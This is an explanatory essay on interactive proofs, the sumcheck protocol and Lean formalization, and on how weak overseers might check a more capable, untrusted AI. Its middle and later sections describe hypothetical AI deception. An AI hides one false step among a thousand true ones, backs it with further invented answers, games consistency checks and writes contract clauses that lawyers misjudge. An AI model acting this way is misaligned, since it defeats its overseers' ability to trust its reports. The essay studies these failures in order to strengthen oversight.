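# How interactive proofs differ from a weak overseer questioning an AI

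## What an interactive proof guarantees, and the overseer it is compared with

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a party with little computing power, the verifier, checks a claim by questioning a much more powerful party, the prover, which it has no reason to trust. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985, as Arora and Barak (2007) recount in *Computational Complexity*. By the end of the decade, researchers in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, had shown that such a verifier can check claims it could never settle alone. AI safety researchers often cite this result because their own problem looks similar, in that a person or a weaker AI model has to decide whether to believe a more capable AI. Whether any of the guarantee carries over to that problem depends on the details of how interactive proofs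 are defined.

### The definition

Every claim in an interactive proof has the form "this string belongs to that language". A language here is a set of strings of zeros and ones that formally describes a yes-or-no problem. For example, the prime numbers, written in binary, form a language. The claim that 91 is prime becomes the claim that 1011011 belongs to this language, which is false because 91 is 7 times 13. A string either belongs to a language or does not, regardless of anyone's opinion.

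The verifier is an algorithm that can toss coins and runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the string. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. The prover is any rule for choosing the next reply from the conversation so far, with no limit on its computing power. In each round the verifier sends a message and the prover replies, and both can take earlier messages into account. The prover sees the verifier's messages but not its coin tosses. At the end the verifier accepts or rejects.

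An interactive proof for a language L is a verifier V for which, in Arora and Barak's version, two things hold for every string x:

- Completeness: if x is in L, there exists a prover P such that V accepts x after questioning P with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every prover P, V accepts x after questioning P with probability at most 1/3.

The definition fixes the verifier before the prover, and one verifier has to work for the whole language. For a true claim, at least one strategy, the honest prover's, has to succeed, while for a false claim every possible strategy has to fail. This bound holds even if a cheating prover knows the verifier's program and has chosen its lies to suit it. The probabilities are over the verifier's own coin tosses and hold for each string separately, so the guarantee covers every claim, not just most of them.

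Soundness is a different sort of assurance from a track record. An overseer who has caught nine in ten of the false answers given by the AI systems tried so far has evidence about those systems and those questions, whereas soundness also covers provers that nobody has built yet. As Goldreich (2007) notes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, proofs of this kind carry a probability of error, but it is explicitly bounded.

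A verifier's acceptance is stronger evidence than its rejection. If the verifier accepts, either the claim is true or an event of small, known probability has occurred. If the verifier rejects, the claim may be false, but it may also be true and the prover incompetent or unwilling. Completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier may be talking to a different one.

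A standard example shows both properties at work. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of the pairs, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone who has found the right renumbering can write it down for others to check. Nobody knows a comparably short written proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, and with only 20 points there are already about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renumberings to rule out. An interactive proof gets around this in a single exchange:

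1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph from which the result came.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover has named the right one.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one the verifier shuffled, so the verifier always accepts. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other. The message then contains no information about the coin, so any prover, however much computing power it has, can only guess, and it guesses right half the time. The verifier only shuffles some numbers and compares two answers, and it never learns why the graphs differ.

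The verifier can reduce an error of 1/2 by repeating the exchange with fresh coin flips and accepting only if the prover succeeds every time. Each run halves the error, so after 20 runs it is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

Arora and Barak prove that a verifier without randomness achieves no more by asking questions than by reading a written proof. A prover who knows such a verifier's program can work out every question in advance, so it can write down the entire conversation for the verifier to check alone. Interaction also adds nothing if the soundness error must be exactly zero. Perfect completeness, which requires the verifier to accept true claims with certainty, does not reduce what interactive proofs can prove.

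### P, NP, PSPACE and the theorem

How hard can the claims be? Complexity theorists answer by comparing classes of problems, and three of these matter here.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a number is prime.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a number N has a factor between 2 and k, the certificate is the factor itself. One division is enough to check it, although nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it.

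PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the primes up to n bits long. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but an algorithm can test them one at a time, reusing the same memory and keeping only a running total. This needs little memory but a lot of time. According to the paper, even the best known method takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

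P is contained in NP. NP is contained in PSPACE because an algorithm with enough time can try every possible certificate, reusing the same memory for each. Most complexity theorists believe the three classes are different, though nobody has proved it.

IP is the class of languages that have an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial number of rounds. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that this class equals PSPACE. A Boston University course handout, *Lecture Notes 22*, dates the result to 26 December 1989, thirteen days after Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan proved a weaker one. In the example, a verifier that could not finish counting the primes in the lifetime of the universe can still check a single untrusted prover's count in polynomial time by questioning that prover.

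IP = PSPACE combines two results. One is that a polynomial-time verifier with one prover can't settle problems outside PSPACE, whatever it asks. This is because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of convincing any such verifier. The algorithm goes through the tree of possible conversations, averaging over the coin flips where the verifier speaks and taking the best reply where the prover speaks. The claim is true if the value at the root is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

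The other result is that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. This is surprising because interaction without randomness gives only NP, and theorists tend to think that randomness alone adds little to what an algorithm can compute, yet the two together go far beyond either. The proof of this result uses arithmetization, which rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) so that the verifier can test the prover at randomly chosen points.

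PSPACE also contains the negation of every problem in it. A verifier who wants a yes-or-no answer can therefore let the prover give either answer and then require a proof of it.

### From the theorem to an overseer

In the oversight setting, an AI gives an answer, and a person or weaker model questions it and then decides whether to accept the answer. No second AI argues the other side. Experimenters call this arrangement consultancy when the AI argues for an answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell just by reading it whether or how it will run. The general problem of rewarding an AI correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what it does is usually called scalable oversight.

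The overseer may lack skill, as with the code, or may only lack time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a language model learning to draft long legal contracts. A lawyer could check every passage of a draft, but training takes a great many drafts, and carefully reading a whole contract yields only one training label.

Irving and colleagues had already used complexity classes to describe levels of supervision. Tasks that people can do themselves correspond to P, because people can demonstrate them. Tasks that people cannot do but can judge from the result, such as a simulated robot's backflip, correspond to NP. For answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find unaided, they proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They showed that debate reaches PSPACE under ideal play. Shamir's theorem shows that interactive proofs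 reach the same class with only one prover, which is much of their appeal to anyone who has one powerful AI and no equally capable opponent for it.

It is easy to see how the parts correspond. Chen and colleagues take the prover to be an AI model and the verifier to be a human, and they remark that the result closely resembles what safe training needs. The theorem turns up in online discussion too: *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post, brings it into an argument about getting answers from an AI that does not share its users' aims. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

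1. The claim that the AI makes is a formal statement with a definite answer.
2. Someone can re-encode that statement as polynomials, and the overseer can evaluate these at whatever points the protocol requires.
3. An honest prover that can answer the overseer's questions exists, and it is the one that the overseer actually gets.
4. The overseer carries out every check correctly and uses randomness that the AI cannot foresee.

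If all four hold, then with high probability the overseer accepts the AI's true claims and rejects its false ones, no matter how much more capable the AI is.

The last premise uses the word "foresee" because some protocols, including the one behind Shamir's theorem, remain sound even though the verifier shows the prover each coin toss after making it. The prover must not know the next toss before it commits to a reply. The graph example is stricter, since a prover who saw the coin toss at all could read off the answer.

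The theorem is well established and has been in textbooks for decades. Applying it to a person or a weaker model questioning a single AI in ordinary language requires checking that each premise still holds, and satisfying only some of them does not give a partial guarantee. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own proposal, describing their complexity arguments as "analogies only". An analogy can suggest a protocol worth trying, but the error bound applies only when the theorem's assumptions hold.

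Some failures of the premises are also worse than others. If the AI cannot or does not compute the replies that an honest prover would give, the overseer will reject true claims. This makes the procedure less useful, but it does not make false claims more likely to be accepted. It is more dangerous if the overseer makes a mistake in its checking or the AI can guess the next question. Soundness assumes that neither happens, and if either does, the theorem puts no limit on how often a false claim succeeds.

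Re-encoding a problem as polynomials, called arithmetization, is a special case. The definition of an interactive proof does not require it, and the graph protocol does not use it. But Shamir's proof uses it to cover all of PSPACE. An overseer who cannot use arithmetization must rely on protocols designed for particular problems, and there may be none for the problem at hand.

Completeness and soundness apply only when there is a formal claim, because without one "true claim" and "false claim" have no exact meaning. Chen and colleagues see this requirement as the main obstacle. They point out that the classical results assume the computation to be checked has a precise mathematical description, such as a program. In their example, whether a passage of a contract is correct depends on human judgement, and nobody has a program for that.

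## Turning an ordinary question into a formal claim

An interactive proof settles whether a string belongs to a fixed language, which is a set of strings. A contract stored as a text file is already a string. But the question "is this contract safe to sign?" does not define a language, because it doesn't specify which party the contract should be safe for, under which country's law, or against which events. Each way of specifying these details gives a different language, and the same contract can belong to one and not to another. Soundness then holds for whichever language the parties chose, even if the overseer had something else in mind.

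The overseer doesn't trust the AI, so it matters who writes the formal version of a question. If the AI writes it, the AI chooses what it has to prove. How much can go wrong depends on the question. Some questions, such as whether a matrix product is right, are already formal. An overseer can translate others into formal terms, though the translation may change their meaning. For the rest, including most questions about contracts, only human judgement determines the right answer.

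### Questions that start out formal

Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices A and B, which are square grids of numbers, and claims that the product is C. This claim is already formal, because the numbers and the rule for multiplying them determine the answer. A verifier can also check it quickly with Freivalds' method, which *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses as an example. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and rejects the claim if the results differ. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns expose the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows, one check takes about three million steps, compared with about a billion for multiplying A and B in the usual way.

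The main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The organizer turns this claim into a list of requirements. Each session has to fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. Every requirement is a comparison of times, so the claim is now definite. But someone had to decide that back-to-back sessions are allowed, and the list leaves out the time it takes to walk between rooms, so a schedule can meet every requirement and still make a speaker late.

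Mathematical theorems are formal in principle, although mathematicians write them in prose and leave much unstated. A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs in full, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that every step follows. Anyone can check a finished Lean proof, like an NP certificate, without questioning or trusting the prover. If the theorem the overseer cares about is already stated in Lean, the first premise holds. But most theorems start out in prose, and someone has to translate them into Lean.

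### How faithfully models translate mathematics

A Lean proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not be the statement the user meant. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two differ. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight AI systems translate each one into Lean, without proving it. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean code, and if two language models both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

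An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with access to search tools and Lean's error messages, wrote statements that compiled in 87.2% of cases, but the judges accepted only 57.7% of the total. Human reviewers then examined all the statements that compiled but that the judges had rejected, and confirmed that most were mistranslations. These made up 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

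Some of these errors are hard to spot. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, assigns an "inverse" to every matrix, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the three human reviewers and one of the two AI judges gave this translation full marks.

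In that example the mistake would keep the overseer from confirming a true claim, because no honest prover can prove a false statement. A translation that is too easy to prove is worse. Some of the other systems wrote statements that were trivially true, or that had conditions nothing could satisfy. An AI can prove such a statement, and Lean will correctly accept the proof, but the result has no bearing on the original question.

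Giving the agent Lean's error messages helped, though less than the compile rate suggests. On average, the messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that the judges then rejected. The agent was revising its statements until they compiled, which was the only test a machine could run, and compiling checks a statement's form without checking whether it has the right meaning.

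Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and 83% from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. Each model had one attempt at each statement and no tools. Two AI models reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled, and attributed only four to translation errors and the rest to mistakes by the judge or flaws in the textbook statements. These figures need caution because Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, mistranslation of textbook mathematics seems to have become uncommon.

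Research mathematics is harder to formalize. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark built from research in theoretical computer science, found that translating a paper's statements still leads to more errors needing expert correction than generating complete proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection from Google DeepMind and others, contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have had to fix 291 statements that did not capture the intended problem. At least 83% of these errors arose in translation. Others came from the original text, which left a convention unstated or was itself wrong. For example, repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

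AI provers have repeatedly proved statements that did not mean what people intended. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on the collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find errors in the statements. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts a less clear-cut case. Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, produced a Lean proof of one reading of a vaguely worded problem, and at first nobody could tell whether Erdős had meant that reading. Mathematicians came to regard the problem as solved, but checking the proof in Lean could not establish which reading Erdős had intended.

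A valid Lean proof does not show that the prose published alongside it is right. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that the mathematicians involved found a gap in ChatGPT's written proof only after Aristotle had finished the Lean version. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

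One good protection is to agree on the formal statement before anyone offers a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the accompanying Lean file uses the statement already in the collection, apart from minor changes such as notation. The AI therefore did not choose what it had to prove. Interactive proofs are defined in the same order, with the language fixed before the prover is introduced.

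### Checked and unchecked proofs in OpenAI's release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to know whether one of those results is true can read just the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean has checked the proof. Someone has to follow the whole argument to check any of the other results.

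OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean would catch a wrong sign in any step it checked, but it would not catch a wrong hypothesis, because it takes a theorem's hypotheses as given and checks only what follows from them.

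OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs without Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Without Lean verification, an overseer has to rely on the model's track record, which can be poor. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project on Erdős problems in which graders judged only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct".

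### When human judgement settles the answer

Mathematicians can usually agree, after some argument, on whether a Lean statement captures a theorem. For a contract, there may be no fact about whether a formal statement captures it. Researchers have modelled such questions in two ways, one in which the human can be wrong and one in which the human can't.

The example of the long legal contract comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which uses human judgement to define what is correct. The paper treats the person as an oracle O, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The task becomes an algorithm M that can consult O at any step, and the language is the set of strings x for which M, using O, outputs 1.

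Take a contract with 1,000 passages. M could show a lawyer each passage, together with any definitions it uses, ask whether it protects the client, and output 1 if the lawyer approves all of them. "This contract is safe to sign" now means "M outputs 1 on this contract". That claim is either true or false, even if nobody can carry out the 1,000 consultations needed to check it. The verifier is an algorithm that tries to settle the claim with only a few consultations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set up the problem this way with two debaters, and Chen and colleagues do so with a single prover. The drawback of adding an oracle is that IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles.

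In this model the lawyer cannot be mistaken. If she misses a loophole in passage 312 and approves it, the contract is still safe by definition. Problems that M never asks about don't affect the result either. For example, two clauses that are harmless separately might together expose the client to a large liability, but asking about every pair of passages as well would require another 499,500 answers.

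Lawyers also disagree, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for by letting the oracle's answers be random. A contract then belongs to the language if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and does not belong if the probability is below 1/3. A contract for which M outputs 1 about half the time falls into neither group, so M defines a language only if the problem excludes such contracts.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead assume a truth that does not depend on anyone's judgement. Their model starts with a set of statements, each definitely true or false, but neither the human nor the AI can look up which are true. The human is now the verifier and can make mistakes. The model excludes statements without a definite truth value, such as "this contract is safe to sign". The client would have to replace that statement with a list of requirements, for example that every cross-reference leads to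 an existing clause, that no payment falls due before delivery, and that no penalty exceeds £1 million.

If passage 312 contains a penalty of £2 million and the lawyer overlooks it, the contract still fails the requirements and the lawyer has made an error. The guarantee depends on how often such errors happen. If two lawyers disagree about the size of the penalty, at least one is wrong. But they might agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a promise to use "reasonable efforts" is enough for this client. The model doesn't cover that question unless something outside their opinions settles it.

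The oracle model covers many more questions, but it can only guarantee agreement with what people would have said. If an AI learned to write clauses that lawyers reliably misjudge, the model would count its contracts as correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is error-prone, and one of their protocols assumes a computation whose output survives a small share of wrong answers. This helps with scattered mistakes but not with a blind spot that affects many of the answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model treats both as errors, as a client who lost money surely would, but it addresses a narrower question. Someone still has to judge, without a proof, whether a contract that meets every requirement on the list is safe to sign.

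### Tasks that nobody can describe

Both versions of the contract example assume that somebody can write down what checking the contract involves, either as a procedure for consulting lawyers or as a list of requirements. Shamir's theorem also requires a description. In the prime-counting example, the verifier has a program for the count and lacks only the time to run it. The protocols of Chen and colleagues also give the verifier a description of the computation, which it is too weak to carry out alone.

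They list as an open problem the case in which the overseer lacks even the description. This is a greater limitation than being unable to do the task, since a lawyer who could not have drafted a contract may still know exactly how to review it. But if a government asks an AI which line of research would most benefit the country over the next fifty years, its officials may be unable to specify any procedure, however slow, whose output they would accept as the right answer.

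Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that their results apply only if the AI can set out its reasoning in a form that people could judge correct, given enough careful analysis. The oracle model cannot express questions that even unlimited analysis would not settle.

The AI itself could propose a description of the task. The untrusted AI would then be making a new claim, in ordinary language, that the description captures what the officials wanted, and they would have to judge that claim without a proof.

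## Why random questions expose lies about polynomials but not about ordinary arguments

Even after the parties have agreed on a formal claim, the verifier has far too little time to work out the answer itself. In the proof of IP = PSPACE, it instead asks the prover about polynomials at randomly chosen points. A prover that lies about the total has to send a polynomial that is wrong at almost every point, so a random point nearly always exposes the lie. An ordinary argument can have one false step while all the others are true, and a random question will probably miss that step.

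### From a formula to a polynomial

In the logical formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃), each variable is true or false. The prover claims to know how many of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. The correct number is 4. If x₂ is false, x₁ must be true and x₃ can be either, which gives two assignments. If x₂ is true, x₃ must be true and x₁ can be either, which gives two more.

Anyone can count to eight, but a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. Arithmetization turns the formula into something that the verifier can test without going through them all. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false and makes these replacements:

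- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a and b" becomes ab.
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

The first bracket of the formula becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The second becomes (1 − x₂) + x₃ − (1 − x₂)x₃, which simplifies to 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃. The whole formula is therefore the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃).

When its inputs are zeros and ones, g equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so its eight values add up to 4.

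The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. For example, g(10, 3, 7) is (10 + 3 − 30)(1 − 3 + 21), or −323. The verifier can compute these values just as easily. To keep the numbers small, the protocol works modulo a prime, here 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. So −323 becomes 81, because −323 + 4 × 101 = 81. The numbers from 0 to 100 then form a finite field. The prime must be larger than any possible count, so that two different counts never leave the same remainder.

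Lund, Fortnow and colleagues first used this approach in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) to check the permanent, a number computed from a matrix. Shamir, and separately Babai and Fortnow, then applied it to logical formulas.

### Following a lie through the sumcheck protocol

The verifier tests the prover's total one variable at a time, using the sumcheck protocol. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial in a single variable X, which should equal the sum of g(X, x₂, x₃) over all four combinations of zeros and ones for x₂ and x₃.

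The true polynomial is 2X + 1. When x₂ is 0, each of the two values of x₃ contributes X, and when x₂ is 1, they contribute 0 and 1 respectively. At X = 0 the polynomial equals 1, the number of satisfying assignments in which x₁ is false. At X = 1 it equals 3, the number in which x₁ is true. The verifier checks that these two values add up to the claimed total of 4, which they do.

Suppose a cheating prover claims 5. If it sends the true polynomial, 2X + 1, the verifier adds 1 and 3, gets 4 and rejects. The prover has to send something else, such as 3X + 1, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5. The verifier can't see that this is wrong, because it doesn't know the true polynomial. But it knows from the formula that the polynomial must be a straight line, and two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. These two meet at X = 0.

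The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. The prover's line has the value 31 at 10, so the prover must now show that the sum of g(10, x₂, x₃) over the remaining variables is 31. The sum is really 21, so the prover still has a false claim to defend, now about two variables instead of three.

The second round repeats the procedure for x₂. The true polynomial is (10 − 9X)(2 − X), or 9X² − 28X + 20, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 21. The prover needs a polynomial whose values add up to 31. Since x₂ appears in both brackets of g, the verifier allows a degree of 2, and two different quadratics can agree at two points. A clever prover could send 8X² − 17X + 20, which passes the addition check and agrees with the true polynomial at 0 and 11. If the verifier picked either of those points, the prover would be left with a true claim and could answer honestly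 from then on. Suppose the verifier picks 3 instead.

After the third round no variables remain, so the verifier can use the formula to compute g at its three random numbers without the prover's help. It then compares the result with the value of the prover's last polynomial.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Where they agree | Random number | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
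| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 9X² − 28X + 20 | 8X² − 17X + 20 | 0 and 11 | 3 | 17 | 41 |
| 3 | −51X + 34 | −27X + 34 | 0 | 7 | 81 | 47 |

The verifier finds that g(10, 3, 7) is 81, not 47, and rejects.

The prover can avoid detection only if its polynomial agrees with the true one at one of the random numbers. The degrees of g in its three variables are 1, 2 and 1, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in the first round, 2/101 in the second and 1/101 in the third. The total is at most 4/101, or about 4%, whatever polynomials the prover sends. Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* proves a slightly looser general bound, which multiplies the number of variables by the highest degree in any variable and divides by the size of the field. Here that is 6/101.

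A larger prime makes the error much smaller. For a formula with 100 variables, the prime has to exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that every possible count has a different remainder when divided by it. If the degree in each variable is at most 10, the error is then below 1 in 10²⁷. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the formula once, but an honest prover may have to add up a huge number of terms to write those polynomials.

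### Why the lie spreads

The fact about straight lines and quadratics is a special case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let p and q be two different polynomials over a finite field F, both of total degree at most d. (The total degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x₁x₂² has degree 3.) The probability that p and q have the same value at a random point is at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

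Because p and q are different polynomials, p − q is not identically zero, and it equals zero exactly where p and q agree. Katz derives the lemma from this in *ZK Proofs*. With one variable, every zero r contributes a factor X − r, and a polynomial of degree d can have at most d such factors. For several variables, the proof treats one variable at a time.

Extending a table of values to a polynomial makes a lie in the table easier to catch with a random check. One of Georgetown University's examples has four entries, 1, 2, 8 and 10, which are the values of a function at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial 1 + 7x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ takes those values and extends the table to every other point in the field. Suppose someone changes the 10 to 11. A person who checks one random entry of the table has a one in four chance of finding the change. But the polynomial for the altered table, 1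 + 7x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, differs from the original wherever x₁ and x₂ are both nonzero, which is 10,000 of the 10,201 points modulo 101.

The effect is greater for larger tables. If one of a table's 1,024 entries is wrong, checking one random entry finds the error about 0.1% of the time. The ten-variable polynomials for the correct and incorrect tables differ at about 90% of points modulo 101, and at an even larger share modulo a larger prime.

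The random check works only because the verifier limits the polynomial's degree. Suppose the verifier in the first round of sumcheck accepted a polynomial of any degree. The cheating prover could then send one of degree 100 that equals 2 at X = 0, where the true value is 1, and matches 2X + 1 at the other 100 points. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5, as required, and the verifier would catch the lie only by picking X = 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Requiring a straight line rules this out, because two different straight lines can agree at no more than one point.

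Claims in PSPACE can also contain "for every" and "there exists", each of which can double the polynomial's degree. The full proof therefore needs an extra step to keep the degree low. Shamir used dummy variables for this, and Shen later found an alternative.

The verifier must also be able to compute the last value itself. It can do this in the example because it has the whole formula, but it could not if one of the terms stood for a human judgement.

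### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an AI writes a 1,000-step argument in ordinary language that a company will be able to repay a loan. Exactly one step is false, and the conclusion depends on it. The overseer can judge any single step correctly but has time for only 20. If she picks them at random, she finds the false step with probability 20/1,000, or 2%. To find it 95% of the time, she has to check 950 steps, almost the whole argument. By contrast, the sumcheck verifier had at least a 96% chance of catching the false count with three random numbers.

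Random checks work better when there are many errors. If 50 of the steps were false, 20 checks would find at least one of them about 64% of the time. But an AI that wants to mislead the overseer has no reason to include 50 false steps when one is enough. Random checks are therefore most useful when a few wrong steps cannot change the conclusion, which Chen and colleagues assume in some of their protocols.

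The overseer could focus on steps that look suspicious instead of choosing at random. This may help a great deal in practice, but it doesn't give a bound on the error. How much it helps depends on how well she can spot a false step before checking it and how well the AI can make that step look routine.

She could also ask follow-up questions. Suppose the false step is that the company's largest customer has agreed to keep buying until 2030, when the agreement really ends in 2027. She asks why sales should stay steady in 2028, and the AI replies that the agreement renews automatically. She asks whether the customer might cancel, and the AI replies that the customer would have to pay a large fee to cancel. Each reply adds a falsehood to explain the previous one. The steps about wages, rent and interest rates are still true, so the AI can answer questions about them truthfully without exposing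 the lie.

If she asks to see the agreement, she will find the real date. But then she is checking the false step itself, and she has to know which step that is. With 1,000 steps to choose from, she could spend all her time asking about the other 999.

The sumcheck prover had much less freedom, because two values of a straight line determine all the others. If the line has the value 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1, its value at X = 10 has to be 21. In ordinary language, true answers often don't constrain the next answer in this way. The overseer may know that the customer has always paid on time and that it placed a large order last month, but neither fact determines when the agreement ends, so the AI can choose a false date that fits both. The AI is like a prover allowed to send a polynomial of degree 100, which can be wrong at one point and right everywhere else.

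Some subjects do link their facts more tightly. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every transaction appears in two accounts, so a dishonest clerk who invents a sale must also falsify a second entry or the books will not balance. This makes fraud harder, but the clerk can still leave thousands of other entries unchanged.

### Cross-checking answers for consistency

An overseer can still use the links between facts by asking an AI several related questions separately and checking whether the answers fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for models whose individual answers people cannot judge. In one of its examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, so it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one forecast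 is wrong, although the overseer doesn't learn which.

These checks can find mistakes by systems that are far better than people at a task. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 positions with no pawns and no possible castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. In 0.6% of them, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Letting the engine search eight times as many moves before each evaluation reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

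Language models did much worse at forecasting. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave clearly incompatible probabilities for an event and its opposite in 10.9% of pairs. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which gives two ways to calculate the probability that two events both happen. GPT-4's answers clearly violated the rule in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers told the model to consider the opposite question before answering, failures on the first check fell to 2.9%, but failures on a check that reworded the question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is now old, and current models may well be more consistent.

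A check can prove that the AI has made a mistake somewhere, but not that it has made none. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". In an interactive proof, by contrast, acceptance is stronger evidence than rejection, and an overseer deciding whether to rely on an answer needs evidence that the answer is right.

Passing many checks might still make it more likely that an AI is right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten checks and two sets of questions whose outcomes were already known. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but for the check on opposites it was between 0.60 and 0.67 on one set of questions and slightly negative on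 the other. The researchers tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

The correlation also comes from forecasters that nobody had tried to make consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. They warn that an AI trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better.

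A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails those on conditional probabilities, because the probability that two events both happen should be the first event's probability times the second's probability given the first, which here is 25%, not the 50% it answers. Adding checks of this kind makes it harder to pass with careless answers, but a well-planned falsehood can satisfy them all.

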